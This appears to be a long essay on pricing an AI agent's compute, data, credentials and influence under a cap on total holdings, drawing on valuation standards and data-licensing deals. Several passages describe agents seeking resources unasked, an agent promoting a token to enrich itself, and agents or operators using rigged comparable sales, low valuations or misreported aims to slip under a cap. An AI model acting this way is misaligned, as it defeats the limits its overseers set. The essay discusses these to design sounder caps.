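# Valuing compute, data, access and influence that have no observable market price

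## What a cap stated in money has to price

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps. It sends messages, runs code, opens accounts and, increasingly, pays for things. An agent that works this way for long enough accumulates money, computing time, data, passwords to other people's systems and perhaps an audience. A value-denominated cap limits the total value of everything the agent holds to a fixed sum of money, say $5 million, whatever the mix. "Holds" here includes anything the agent can use at will, even if no one would call it property.

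A cap stated in money needs a price for every item it covers, but several of the most important items have no observable market price. Valuers and economists can estimate the missing prices, but their methods can give very different figures for the same item.

### Why a total, and why in money

The usual argument for limiting what agents hold starts from what they need. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, put forward a "resource constraint thesis", which holds that an agent cannot get far with any goal without money, energy and above all compute, since an AI cannot even run without compute. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, warn that an agent may start gathering resources unasked because they make nearly every goal easier, and note that safety evaluators count the ability to acquire them as a dangerous capability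 in itself. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems could together hold enough to move markets, sway politics or keep resources out of human use. An agent can also do harm with very few resources, but a cap addresses only the harms that require more.

Separate limits on resources such as chips and cash fail because an agent can convert one resource into another. An agent at its compute limit can hold cash and rent machines when it needs them, and an agent at its cash limit can prepay a cloud provider. Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency is so easily exchanged for goods and services that the ability to acquire it is virtually the ability to acquire resources. Less tangible holdings can be converted too. Their best-known case is Terminal of Truths, an AI agent with a wallet containing a joke token called $GOAT. After learning of the token, the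 agent began to promote it, and the value of its own holding rose past $1 million. The agent had turned its ability to get attention into money. The number of tokens in its wallet need not have changed, so a limit on that number could have missed the gain.

A cap on the total closes this route by adding everything up:

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ ≤ C

Here q is the quantity of each holding, p its price per unit, and C the cap. If the agent swaps $10,000 of cash for $10,000 of computing time, one term falls and another rises by the same amount, so the agent gains no room under the cap. This works only if the prices in the formula are close to those at which the agent can convert one holding into another. If the formula counts a kind of data at half what it costs to buy, every $1 million of cash the agent spends on that data lowers its counted total by $500,000 and frees that much room for other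 holdings.

If a holding has no price, the formula can't be evaluated. Suppose the agent's priced holdings total K and it has one other item worth v. The agent complies if v is no more than C − K. Without v, we can't tell whether it complies, however precisely we value the other holdings. Leaving the item out sets its price at zero, which gives the agent a reason to move its wealth into that item. Treating its price as unlimited amounts to a ban. Any treatment in between places a value on the item, even if the author doesn't acknowledge it.

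The value v need not be exact when the agent is well below the cap. If the agent has $2 million of room and no reasonable estimate of a mailing list's value exceeds $200,000, a regulator needs no more precise figure. But errors add up across estimates for several unpriced holdings, and an agent that gathers as much as it is allowed to will usually be close to the cap, where those errors decide whether it is found to be over.

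A more basic objection is that some things should not be added together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that no defensible exchange rate links an exposed customer record, a dollar and a compliance breach, and that whoever fixes such a rate merely hides a value judgement in a constant. That argument concerns the harm agents do, whereas the cap concerns what they hold. The objection is somewhat weaker for the cap because people do buy computing time and datasets, which gives the regulator a market rate for some holdings. It still applies in full to holdings that nobody buys.

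### Market value and the evidence for it

The standard measure of what an asset is worth is its market value. *International Valuation Standards* (2024), published by the International Valuation Standards Council (IVSC), a non-profit body that writes rules for professional valuers, defines this as an estimate of the amount an asset should fetch on a given date. It assumes a willing buyer and a willing seller dealing at arm's length after proper marketing, both informed, prudent and under no pressure. A plainer term, used here, is exchange value. Because the sale is hypothetical, an asset can have an exchange value even if nobody has ever sold one like it, but in the hard cases the evidence needed to estimate that value is missing.

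IVSC distinguishes this from "investment value", which is what an asset is worth to a particular owner with particular aims and corresponds to value to the holder. It also recognises that two assets can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and a formula that only adds separate values leaves out that extra worth.

Accountants have gone further than most in grading the evidence. The international standard on fair value, IFRS 13, which the IFRS Foundation publishes, asks companies to estimate the price of an orderly sale between market participants on the measurement date. Where nobody can observe a price for an identical asset, the company must use another technique, and must rely as much as possible on observable inputs and as little as possible on unobservable ones. The standard sorts inputs into three levels:

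- Level 1 inputs are quoted prices in active markets for identical assets, without adjustment. Shares on a busy stock exchange are the model case.
- Level 2 inputs are other observable facts, such as the quoted price of a similar asset.
- Level 3 inputs are unobservable, which in practice means assumptions about what a buyer would pay.

Grant Thornton's *Insights into IFRS 13* (2021) explains that quoted prices have the highest priority and that Level 3 measurements carry the heaviest disclosure requirements. According to IFRS Community's *Fair Value Hierarchy (IFRS 13)*, a whole measurement takes the level of the lowest-level input that is significant to it. A valuation with one significant unobservable input is therefore Level 3, even if all its other inputs are market prices.

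Without a Level 1 price, an appraiser (whoever produces the valuation) can estimate value from sales of similar things, the cost of a replacement, or the income the holding is expected to bring. All three methods are harder to use in a thin market, where trades are too few or too private to establish a reliable price.

### Four hard cases

Reserved compute is a contractual right to use a stated quantity of computing capacity over a future period. It comes closest of the four to having a market price, because cloud companies post hourly rates for the same chips. But a posted rate is for an hour of use now, from one provider, on standard terms. A reservation may run for a year on privately negotiated terms, and may forbid resale. The valuation belongs at Level 2 if the posted rate determines nearly all of the value, and at Level 3 if the adjustment for length, resale restrictions or the risk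 of the provider failing is large.

Proprietary data is information that the holder has and that others cannot freely obtain. Sales are few and mostly private, and no two datasets are quite alike. A buyer can hardly judge a dataset without seeing it, and after seeing it may already have much of what they would be paying for. Because data can be copied, each sale also makes it less exclusive. Accounting rules let a company revalue an intangible asset to its current fair value only if an active market exists, and Moore Global's *IAS 38 Intangible Assets* notes that such markets are uncommon. Valuations of proprietary data therefore fall under Level 3 of the fair value hierarchy, which covers estimates that rely on unobservable inputs.

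Insider access is a standing ability to reach people, systems or information that outsiders cannot, such as an administrator's password, a place in a private channel, or an official who will take a call. There is almost no lawful trade in it, because the grantor gave the access to one party for one purpose, and selling it on would often be a breach of contract or a crime. It is doubtful whether insider access counts as an asset, which IVSC defines as a right to an economic benefit, since a password that the client can cancel tomorrow is a weak right. An appraiser could classify it as Level 3 or conclude that there is nothing to value, but an agent may be able to do more with that password than with a large sum of cash.

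Social influence is the ability to change what people believe or do, through an audience, a reputation or persuasive skill. Newsletters and online accounts are sometimes sold, usually on undisclosed terms. A reputation normally sells only with the business that carries it, and an agent's persuasive skill does not sell apart from the agent. So social influence is also Level 3, and company accounts are of little help in valuing it. Moore Global lists brands, publishing titles and customer lists among the things a company cannot record as assets if it built them itself. A publisher's books can therefore show no value for a large and devoted readership. A cap based on company accounts would exempt the influence an agent builds for itself, which is the kind Terminal of Truths turned into money.

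### Who gains from a low figure

The appraised party is whoever the cap binds and the valuation affects. It can be the agent, its operator (the person or firm running it) or its developer. Today it will seldom be the agent in any legal sense. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* points out that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, not as persons who can own things, so the wallet and the contracts belong to someone else. Arbel and colleagues would change this with the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, which holds property in its own name. The cap would then bind the company, and the AIs managing its assets would have their own reasons to care about the valuation.

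Any party under the cap has an incentive to value its holdings low, because C is fixed and each dollar off the valuation leaves a dollar more room. Under a $10 million cap, a dataset valued at $6 million leaves room for $4 million of other holdings, while the same dataset valued at $2 million leaves room for $8 million. A firm selling the dataset or borrowing against it would want the higher valuation. The incentive does little damage at Level 1, where anyone can check the quoted price, but at Level 3 the appraised party often knows more about the holding than anyone else does and may choose the assumptions.

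### The limits agents have now

Deployed agents do have limits in money, but these cap what the agent pays out, not what it holds. Singapore's rules for personal e-wallets cap both. According to the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2024), a "stock cap" limits what a wallet may hold at any moment to S$20,000, and a "flow cap" limits what may leave it over twelve months to S$100,000. The stock cap is easy to apply because the wallet contains only money.

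Flow caps are the norm for agents. Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, lets users limit what an agent's wallet sends per transaction, day, week and month, with a default of 100 USDC a month, and restrict the addresses it deals with. None of these policies limits the wallet's balance. Coinbase's wallets for agents cap spending per session and the size of each transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Visa's arrangement with OpenAI adds merchant restrictions and approval requirements, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). OpenAI launched its own ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 and expects users to delegate purchases within limits on amount, category or period, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Some controls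 are narrow even as limits on spending. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) observes that Cloudflare's wallets limit single payments but not sequences of them.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), a paper on budgets for AI agents, begins with an engineering team that deployed a research system of four agents. Two of them fell into a loop, ran unnoticed for eleven days and produced a bill of $47,000. The paper compares eight popular frameworks for building agents and finds that all of them limit iterations and running time, but none has a formal cost budget. It proposes giving each resource its own budget, for example 100,000 tokens of text, 50 calls to outside services and $5 of external cost, and stopping the agent when any one of them runs out. Because the budgets are separate, this approach doesn't need prices to combine the resources into a single total.

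Spending limits avoid the valuation problem for a similar reason, since every payment has a known amount. But they miss whatever the agent gains without paying, such as gifts, free access, a growing readership, or a rise in the price of assets it already holds.

Some proposals resemble a cap on total holdings. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) sets a money ceiling that rises with an agent's tested robustness, but the ceiling applies to the penalties the agent could owe under its current contracts, which are liabilities rather than holdings. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes hard ceilings on how much agency developers may build into a system. Arbel and colleagues come closest. In a single clause, they mention licensing that would tie an A-corp's size to its record of trustworthiness, but they do not specify how to measure size. Detailed proposals for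 a cap on the money value of everything an agent holds are hard to find, as are implementations.

One reason may be that many people in the payments business doubt that agents should hold anything. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) calls it a first mistake to assume that agents will need their own money. That may well be right about cash, but an agent that spends only by permission can still accumulate data, credentials and readers, and then nearly everything it holds has no market price.

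### The example agent

Valuation methods are easier to compare when they are all applied to one case. The agent below and its figures are invented. The agent has a cap of $5 million and five holdings. The GPUs are graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI models run.

| Holding | Terms |
|---|---|
| Cash | $1 million |
| Reserved compute | 200 GPUs for one year, or 1,752,000 GPU-hours, at $2 an hour, payable as used; open rental costs $4 an hour |
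| Proprietary data | One proprietary dataset |
| Insider access | An administrator credential at a client firm, which the client granted free |
| Social influence | A newsletter with 400,000 subscribers |

The cash is the only holding that can go into the formula unchanged. The compute has two prices, but neither is for the reservation itself, and the last three holdings have no price.

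## Pricing by comparable sales

The most direct way to price the example agent's dataset is the comparables method, in which an appraiser takes the prices others have paid for similar datasets and adjusts them for the differences. Estate agents price houses the same way, using recent sales in the same street.

### The case for the method

Comparable sales are useful evidence because buyers lose money if they overpay, whereas someone can forecast a dataset's income too optimistically without losing any. IVSC regards prices from an active market as generally the strongest evidence of value, and prefers completed deals to intended ones. A value-denominated cap is another reason to start with comparable sales, since it depends on realistic conversion prices and a recent sale shows a price at which an asset was actually converted into money.

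A price based on comparable sales does not depend on the holder's aims. Maras (2024), in *Valuing the 'new oil'*, explains that market value leaves out any factor specific to one buyer or seller. This is a considerable advantage when the holder is an AI agent, because nobody has to establish its aims, which may be hard to discover and which it may misreport. Two agents with identical datasets get the same figure, even if one has a plan that makes the data ten times as useful to it.

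Other people can also repeat the valuation. IVSC requires the valuer to record why they made each adjustment and how they arrived at its size. A regulator with the list of deals and the adjustments can redo the calculation and ask why a particular deal is missing.

### From a list of deals to one figure

The appraiser first chooses a unit of comparison. For buildings this is often the price per square metre, but the data trade has no agreed equivalent. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, distinguish five candidates: the token (the smallest fragment that a model processes), the single record, the dataset, the corpus of many datasets, and the continuous stream. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) argues that one work adds close to nothing to a very large training corpus, and that deals are usually for the corpus or for access to it.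 If so, an appraiser can't safely multiply a price per book to value a library, or divide the price of a library to value a book.

Next, the appraiser looks for comparable transactions. IVSC prefers several transactions to one, close matches to loose ones and recent deals to old ones. It also asks for reliable sources, enough detail to understand what the buyer got and, for most purposes, arm's-length deals between unrelated parties. Where sales are scarce, asking prices can support a valuation but should not be its only basis.

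The appraiser then adjusts each price for how that asset differs from the one being valued. The main differences Maras lists for data are exclusivity, accuracy, completeness, timeliness and a usable format, which raise the value, and restrictions on use and legal risks, which lower it. If the comparable dataset was fresher than the agent's, the appraiser marks its price down before applying it.

The adjusted prices seldom agree, so the last step is to reconcile them into one figure. When different methods give different values, the IVSC asks for a reasoned choice instead of an average.

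For intangible assets, IVSC adds that the valuer should use comparables only if there is information on arm's-length deals in similar assets at or near the valuation date, and only if that information is enough to adjust for every significant difference. Its examples of intangibles that sometimes meet these conditions are broadcast spectrum, internet domain names and taxi licences, but not data. In *Valuing Data*, a discussion paper for IVSC, Konialidis accepts that some data trades directly but warns that an owner may struggle to find a market for a dataset on its own.

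### What buyers have paid for data

AI developers have bought enough data since 2023 to test this. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 major deals up to 2025, and Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) tracks more than 40 publisher deals up to late November 2026. The table gives some of the better-documented cases. The largest sum comes from a legal settlement, which the Authors Guild describes in *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

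| Deal | Date | Reported price | What the payer got | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million over five years, in cash and credits | News archive and current articles | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
| News Corp and Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Archive and new articles, for a chatbot and for training | Everything-PR |
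| Reddit and Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year | Continuing access to users' posts, for search and training | Everything-PR |
| New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | News, recipes and sport, for products and training | Everything-PR |
| Indian Express Group and OpenAI | September 2026 | About $3 million a year | Not stated | Everything-PR |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 a title, half of it to the author | Training rights to non-fiction books | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
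| Freepik and unnamed AI firms | 2024 | 2–4 cents an image, about $6 million in all | About 200 million stock images | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
| Authors and Anthropic | Final approval July 2026 | $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book | Release from claims over past copying | Authors Guild |

These figures are less reliable than they look, though many valuers of intangibles have worse. Most of the sums come from press reports. News Corp confirmed its deal with Meta without giving terms, according to Engadget's *Meta signs a multimillion dollar AI licensing deal with News Corp*, and the price comes from the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. Most deals also have no known price. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 public data deals and found that 57 disclosed no sum. Everything-PR finds a figure for only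 about one deal in five, and notes that the averages in circulation are based on a handful of the largest publishers. An appraiser valuing a small or specialised dataset therefore has few comparable prices to use.

The prices also vary widely. News Corp gets roughly seventeen times as much a year from OpenAI as the Indian Express Group reportedly does. Some of that gap must reflect the number of titles, their language and the size of the archive, but an appraiser can't tell how much without a count of articles or words. Bargaining power presumably explains some of it too. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues found, and the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* reports the complaint that many separate publishers face a few very rich buyers. In a market this thin, one buyer's change of strategy could shift the price of every later comparable sale.

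### Settlements, licences and sales

The table mixes transactions of different kinds, and an appraiser who treats them as prices for the same thing will go badly wrong.

The Anthropic settlement is the clearest case of a payment that bought neither data nor the right to use it. Authors sued the company, which develops the Claude models, for downloading their books from pirate libraries, and it paid about $3,000 a book to settle. The judge had ruled in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was lawful but acquiring them from pirate sites was not, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The Authors Guild says the authors gave up only claims over past acquisition and copying, and that Anthropic must destroy the files. Anthropic also told the court that the pirated collections were not in the training corpus of any model it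 had released commercially.

The sum reflects the risk of a trial. A defendant will pay up to roughly pD plus its legal costs, where p is the probability of losing and D is the damages it expects if it loses. The Authors Guild gives the statutory minimum for ordinary infringement as $750 a work and the ceiling as $150,000. The list has about 482,000 books, so D is between roughly $360 million and $72 billion. An appraiser can learn little from p or D about how useful the books are as data.

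Even the price per book depends on which books one counts. Publishers Weekly (2025) reports that as many as seven million works at first seemed eligible, but most failed the legal requirements. A total of $1.5 billion comes to about $3,100 per qualifying work, or about $214 per work across all seven million.

*Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) reports that the court found the parties had negotiated at arm's length. In class actions, arm's-length negotiation is a safeguard against collusion between the two sides. Market value also requires that neither side acts under compulsion, and a company facing a possible bill of $72 billion is under considerable pressure.

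The fee for a non-exclusive licence is closer to an ordinary price, but it covers only permission to use the data for a limited time. The owner keeps the data and can license it again, so any single fee is only part of what the data is worth to its owner. Reddit licensed its posts to Google in February 2024 and to OpenAI in May. Konialidis describes the same practice among geophysical survey companies, which gather data under contract for one oil company and then sell it to others.

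The buyer in an outright sale gains the right to grant all future licences, as well as the seller's own use of the data, and so should be willing to pay more than for a single licence. An outright sale price is the best comparison for a dataset the agent owns, but there is almost no evidence of such prices. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's list contains no outright sale of a dataset. The nearest entries are purchases of companies or stakes in them, such as 49% of the data-labelling firm Scale AI for $14.3 billion, where the price also covers staff, software and customers.

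Some licences are partly settlements. Jia and colleagues mark four of their 73 deals as linked to litigation and doubt that the parties to such deals negotiated at arm's length. Everything-PR reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo ended a lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement. It also quotes News Corp's chief executive as saying of AI companies that do not pay, "we'll sue you". An appraiser can't see how much of a fee was paid for data rather than to settle or avoid a lawsuit.

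### Where the appraiser has a choice

Discretion is the range of figures an appraiser can reach without breaking the rules of the method. In pricing by comparable sales, it begins with the choice of deals. IVSC says similar assets make better evidence but does not say how similar they must be. Even news licences differ in the rights they grant. Digiday notes that the New York Times agreement lets Amazon train its models on the articles, while the announcement of the Washington Post's deal with OpenAI does not mention training. One appraiser could reasonably accept both deals as comparables, and another could reject one of them.

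It is hard even to establish whether a deal is exclusive. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say that exclusive data commands a premium, without estimating its size, and class News Corp's deal with OpenAI as exclusive. But News Corp later announced deals with Apple in 2025 and Meta in 2026, so either the exclusivity was limited or the classification is wrong. An appraiser using the OpenAI deal to value non-exclusive data will discount its price only if they accept that the deal was exclusive.

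A discount for poor marketability lowers the value of an asset that is slow or difficult to sell. IVSC lets the valuer calculate it by "any reasonable method". The usual methods compare freely traded shares with restricted shares in the same company, but data has no such pairs. Many definitions of value allow a discount for restrictions inherent in the asset but forbid one for restrictions specific to its owner. An operator who forbids its agent to sell a dataset should therefore not get a lower valuation for it, because the restriction is specific to that operator.

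Selling a very large block of shares may push the price down, so valuers sometimes value the block below the quoted price. IVSC notes that the rules on fair value for financial reporting prohibit this discount. Whoever writes a cap has good reason to prohibit it too, because otherwise an agent that cornered a resource would get a discount for doing so.

Konialidis points out that a satellite image loses much of its value when a newer one replaces it, while a long series of images can keep its value. Legal changes also affect prices. Buyers who signed before the 2025 ruling in the Anthropic case may have paid partly for protection against a risk that has since shrunk. IVSC prefers recent deals but sets no cut-off date.

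Bundled payments leave the price of the data unclear. OpenAI paid News Corp partly in credits for its own services, and the Canadian publisher Village Media gets funding, credits and technical support, but no cash figure is stated. Credits worth $2 million at list price may cost the buyer much less to supply, and the seller might never have bought them. If a $6 million deal includes these credits, an appraiser can value the data at anywhere from $4 million to $6 million.

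The most serious weakness is that the appraised party can arrange a comparable sale itself. A recent sale of the asset being valued normally deserves heavy weight, so an agent near its cap has a reason to sell at a low price. It could license its dataset cheaply to a friendly firm and collect the difference as a favour elsewhere. Requiring the parties to be unrelated rules out only the crudest version of this, because two agents with different owners can license data cheaply to each other, giving both a low comparable without either losing anything. IVSC's *IVS (effective 31 January 2028) Exposure Draft* (2026) would require valuers to assess whether client-supplied data is reasonable, and lists traceability among the qualities of good data. But an appraiser who traces a price to a genuine contract still doesn't know what else passed between the parties.

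### The example agent's dataset

In this hypothetical example, the appraiser finds three licences for datasets similar to the agent's. The agent owns its dataset outright and has not licensed it to anyone.

| Licence | Price | Age of deal | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.0 million | Two months | Non-exclusive, one year, cash |
| B | $2.4 million | One year | Non-exclusive, three years, cash |
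| C | $6.0 million | Two years | Exclusive, three years, partly in computing credits |

An appraiser can defend $1.0 million by pointing out that A is the most recent deal and that its buyer paid in cash. If such datasets have become easier to find, nobody would pay the prices in B and C today.

The case for $2.4 million is that the median does not depend on one unusual deal. B is also a cash deal, and its three-year term is closer to ownership than A's one-year term.

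An appraiser who prefers $6.0 million can reply that the agent has exclusive control of its data and that only C's buyer paid for exclusivity. Even C's price may be too low, since its buyer loses access after three years and the agent does not.

All three arguments rely on factors that IVSC tells valuers to consider but does not rank. Including its $1 million of cash, the agent's counted total is $2.0 million, $3.4 million or $7.0 million, before the compute, the credential or the newsletter is valued. The lowest total is $3.0 million under the $5 million cap and the highest is $2.0 million over it, so the valuation determines whether the agent complies.

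Agreeing on a single deal would narrow the range less than one might hope. Suppose everyone accepts B as the starting point. One appraiser adds nothing for exclusivity, takes off 30% for poor marketability and a further 25% for age:

$2.4 million × 0.70 × 0.75 = $1.26 million

Another doubles the price for exclusivity and makes no deductions, which gives $4.8 million. Both sets of percentages are invented, but the published data deals offer no firm basis for rejecting either.

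For a cap, $1.0 million looks the weakest of the three headline figures, because a cap should count everything the agent holds and A is the price of one year's shared use. The cap's rules could address this by requiring comparables to carry the same rights as the holding. Only C comes close to meeting that requirement, and it is a single two-year-old deal, paid partly in credits of uncertain value. On a strict reading, relying on C alone fails both of IVSC's conditions for using comparables on an intangible asset, so the appraiser should use another method.

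## Pricing by what replacement would cost

The replacement-cost method values a holding at what it would cost to obtain an equivalent today. It uses current prices along with records of what the holding cost to make. Such records usually exist even when nobody has sold anything similar.

### The case for cost

A firm that has never sold a dataset still has invoices for storage and computing, and wage records for the people who collected and cleaned the data. A regulator can check these against bank statements. An AI agent's operator should have better records than most, because cloud providers and model developers bill by the hour or by the token.

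Replacement cost also limits what buyers will pay. Someone who can build an equally good dataset for $1 million has little reason to buy one for $2 million, unless building it would take too long or might fail. Replacement cost is therefore a rough ceiling on exchange value, but only if a buyer can build an equivalent. The ceiling is useful for a value-denominated cap because if every holding is valued at its replacement cost and the total is still below the cap, the agent complies, whatever the holdings would sell for. A holding can sell for less than its replacement cost, since a firm can easily spend $3 million on data that nobody wants.

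### From money spent to a value

Historical cost is what the holder paid. It is the easiest cost to verify, but it can be a poor guide to today's value if prices or techniques have changed. Reproduction cost is what an exact replica would cost at today's prices. Replacement cost is what something equally useful would cost today using current methods. For example, the reproduction cost of an old stone building includes stonemasons' wages, but its replacement cost may be that of a concrete building.

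The cost of an exact replica can understate the value of data. Soloveichik (2023) singles out the minimal cost of copying, which is close to zero for a digital file. But only someone who already has the file can copy it. A cap's rules should specify the replacement cost to a party that starts without the data, or an operator could argue that its dataset is worth a few cents.

A newly built equivalent may also be better than the holding, so the appraiser makes up to three deductions:

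value = cost of a new equivalent − physical deterioration − functional obsolescence − economic obsolescence

Physical deterioration is wear, which hardly affects data. Functional obsolescence is a loss of value from outdated design, such as an awkward file format or missing fields. Economic obsolescence is a loss of value from outside causes, such as a privacy law that forbids the main use of the data or a free public dataset that covers the same material. Replacement cost already excludes the extra expense of old methods, so an appraiser who starts from it and also deducts that expense as functional obsolescence would count it twice.

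### Data in the national accounts

The largest official use of cost to value data is in national accounts, the statistics from which governments calculate gross domestic product. Most countries follow an international standard, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The 2008 edition counted the cost of putting data into a database but not the cost of obtaining the data. The 2025 edition treats data as a produced asset, like software or a building, if it is digital and brings an economic benefit when used in production. The *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts*, from the international working group that prepares revisions of the standard (ISWGNA), recommends that statisticians value data an organisation makes for its own use at the sum of the costs of making it.

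The draft text in the UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024) lists the main costs as planning how to produce the data, recording and storing the information, and cleaning and organising it. Statisticians add overheads, depreciation of the equipment and a return on capital. They leave out the cost of analysing the data and the value of the software that collects it, which is a separate asset.

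No country has obtained these costs directly from the organisations that produce data, so statisticians estimate them from wages:

cost of data = m × the sum, over occupations, of (workers × average wage × share of time spent producing data)

Here m is a mark-up that covers everything except wages.

ISWGNA chose cost largely by elimination. The SNA's preferred basis for valuation is actual prices, but organisations make most of their data themselves. In a 2019 European survey, 15.3% of large businesses used data analytics, and only 1.3% of those bought the data. Datasets also differ so much that the price of one is poor evidence of another's value. ISWGNA rejected forecasts of future income too, because the value of data depends so heavily on how its holder uses it. The sum of costs includes nothing for exclusivity, which ISWGNA itself describes as one of the "central pillars" of data's value.

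### Canada's two answers

Statistics Canada was among the first to try the method. Its 2019 paper *The value of data in Canada* estimated that Canadian organisations invested between C$9.4 billion and C$14.2 billion in data in 2018, and that the stock of data at the end of that year was worth between C$105 billion and C$151 billion. Statistics Canada had no information on how workers divided their time, so it picked eight occupational groups and made what it called "subjective assumptions" about the share of time each spent producing data. The table compares some of these assumptions with the default shares that ISWGNA later published for the closest matching occupations.

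| Occupation | Statistics Canada, 2019 | ISWGNA default |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry clerks | 100% | 64% |
| Survey interviewers | 90–100% | 52% |
| Customer and information services representatives | 30–50% | 3–4% |
| Mathematicians, statisticians and actuaries | 20–30% | 25% |
| Economists | 20–30% | 8% |

Customer service workers affect the estimate most, accounting for C$3.6 billion to C$6.0 billion of the investment, or about 40%. Uncertainty about their time produces half the width of the overall range. At ISWGNA's 4%, the same wages would contribute less than C$0.5 billion.

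The national total is less fragile than this suggests. ISWGNA notes that methods that give lower shares also tend to include more occupations that produce data, so the totals are similar. An appraiser valuing one dataset can't rely on errors cancelling out, because only a few people, or a single agent, may have worked on it.

Statistics Canada then changed its method twice (Amegble, Bugge and Sinclair, 2023, *Estimation of Investment in and Stock of Data and Databases*). The second version identified occupations from job advertisements on a website, but the agency dropped it because the results depended too much on which jobs happened to be listed. The third version used a larger bank of advertisements and excluded occupations likely to be making other assets, such as software. Its estimates for 2018 were lower than the 2019 estimates, by 33% to 41% for investment in data and databases and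 by 70% to 75% for the stock. The stock fell further mainly because the agency had cut the assumed useful life of data from 25 years to six or seven (the paper gives both figures).

Inflation may explain a little of the fall. The comparison labels both sets of totals as 2012 dollars, but the older set matches the totals the 2019 paper gave in current prices. Most of the change must still come from the assumptions, since both methods describe the same year. Amegble and colleagues call the estimates "extremely sensitive" to method. In 2025 the office was still testing ISWGNA's recommendations, according to *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (2025). Unlike these statisticians, an operator close to its cap has something to gain from a low figure.

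### Choices that lower the figure

Invoices show what an operator spent, but often not how much of it went on the dataset. Suppose the example agent gathered its data during a $2 million project that also served paying clients. Its operator allocated 40% of the bill, or $0.8 million, to the data, but another appraiser might use the same invoices and allocate 15%, or $0.3 million. The dispute is over how to divide the agent's computing time, much as it would be over working hours with human staff, and a single run may both answer a client's question and record the answer for later use.

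The estimator also has to choose a mark-up for overheads. In 2019 Statistics Canada added about 53% to wages for all other costs, while ISWGNA's numerical example adds 146%. For the same wages, the second mark-up gives a total about 60% higher.

A valuation can also depend on the holder's intentions. The draft SNA text values data for sale at its market price, and data for the holder's own use normally at its cost. If a cap copied this rule, an operator could lower a valuation by declaring that it had no plans to sell.

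Claims that data is obsolete are hard to refute because data loses value when people stop needing it, and this leaves no visible trace. ISWGNA suggests an average useful life of five years, while Australia's first estimates used three. Suppose the example dataset is two years old and loses the same amount of value each year. Starting from $0.8 million, it would now be worth $0.27 million with a three-year life, $0.48 million with a five-year life, and $0.74 million with Canada's original 25-year life. A Japanese survey of people who produce data at work gives some support for both short and long lives. Of those asked how long their organisations used the data, 36% said one to three years and 13.5% said fifteen years or more.

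An appraiser who wants a low figure can also assume the cheapest technique for rebuilding the data. They might base the estimate on a trial with the easiest tenth of the records, or assume that the first attempt succeeds. They might also leave out the cost of checking the result, or of licences for sources that were once free.

ISWGNA limits discretion by publishing defaults. A statistical office without better evidence should use the standard list of occupations and the standard time shares, and should not replace only one of them with its own. A cap could likewise fix the mark-up, the useful life and the rule for dividing joint costs. These defaults would be wrong for many datasets, but at least the operator would not be choosing the values. They could not fix the cost of rebuilding a particular dataset, because that depends on its contents.

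### Free data and holdings nobody can rebuild

Some valuable data costs almost nothing to collect. When a cashier scans a customer's shopping, the shop gets a payment and a record of what people buy. ISWGNA tells statisticians not to count the cashier's wages as a cost of data, because the record is incidental to the job. That is reasonable, since the shop would value the same record equally if the customer had ordered online. But excluding the wages leaves very little cost to count. Statistics Canada also notes that recording one more observation often costs close to nothing, as when sensors do it automatically. *Enterprise Value and the Value of Data* goes further, arguing that firms capture data instead of buying it, so the invoices and receipts that a cost valuation depends on may not exist.

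An agent collects data all the time as it works. A purchasing agent learns what hundreds of suppliers charge, and a customer service agent learns what people complain about. The historical cost of these records is close to zero, but a newcomer might have to run a similar business for years to get them. An appraiser could therefore value the data at almost nothing, using historical cost, or at the cost of running such a business for years, using replacement cost.

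Other holdings can't be rebuilt at any price. Statistics Canada gives an invented example in which a firm called SearchBook has years of data on its books at $5 million. The developer of a shopping-list app needs a history of people's purchases and buys the data for $200 million. The developer would presumably have collected the same history itself if it could have done so for $5 million, but it can't go back and record past purchases, so the cost of collecting the data doesn't limit its price. Statistics Canada calls its own investment figures a lower bound because they leave out what the data might earn in future.

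The example agent's administrator credential has the same problem, since the client granted it free and nobody else can issue another. Advertising might replace the newsletter's 400,000 subscribers, but it could not replace the trust of the present ones. The appraiser should report that the replacement-cost method cannot value holdings like these. Entering the small sum the holder spent would make the formula count some of the agent's most exclusive holdings as worth almost nothing.

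### When rebuilding gets cheaper

The example agent's dataset cost $0.8 million to collect, but current AI tools might rebuild it for $0.2 million. Including its $1 million of cash but excluding its other holdings, the agent has $1.8 million if the dataset is valued at its original cost and $1.2 million if it is valued at the cost of rebuilding it.

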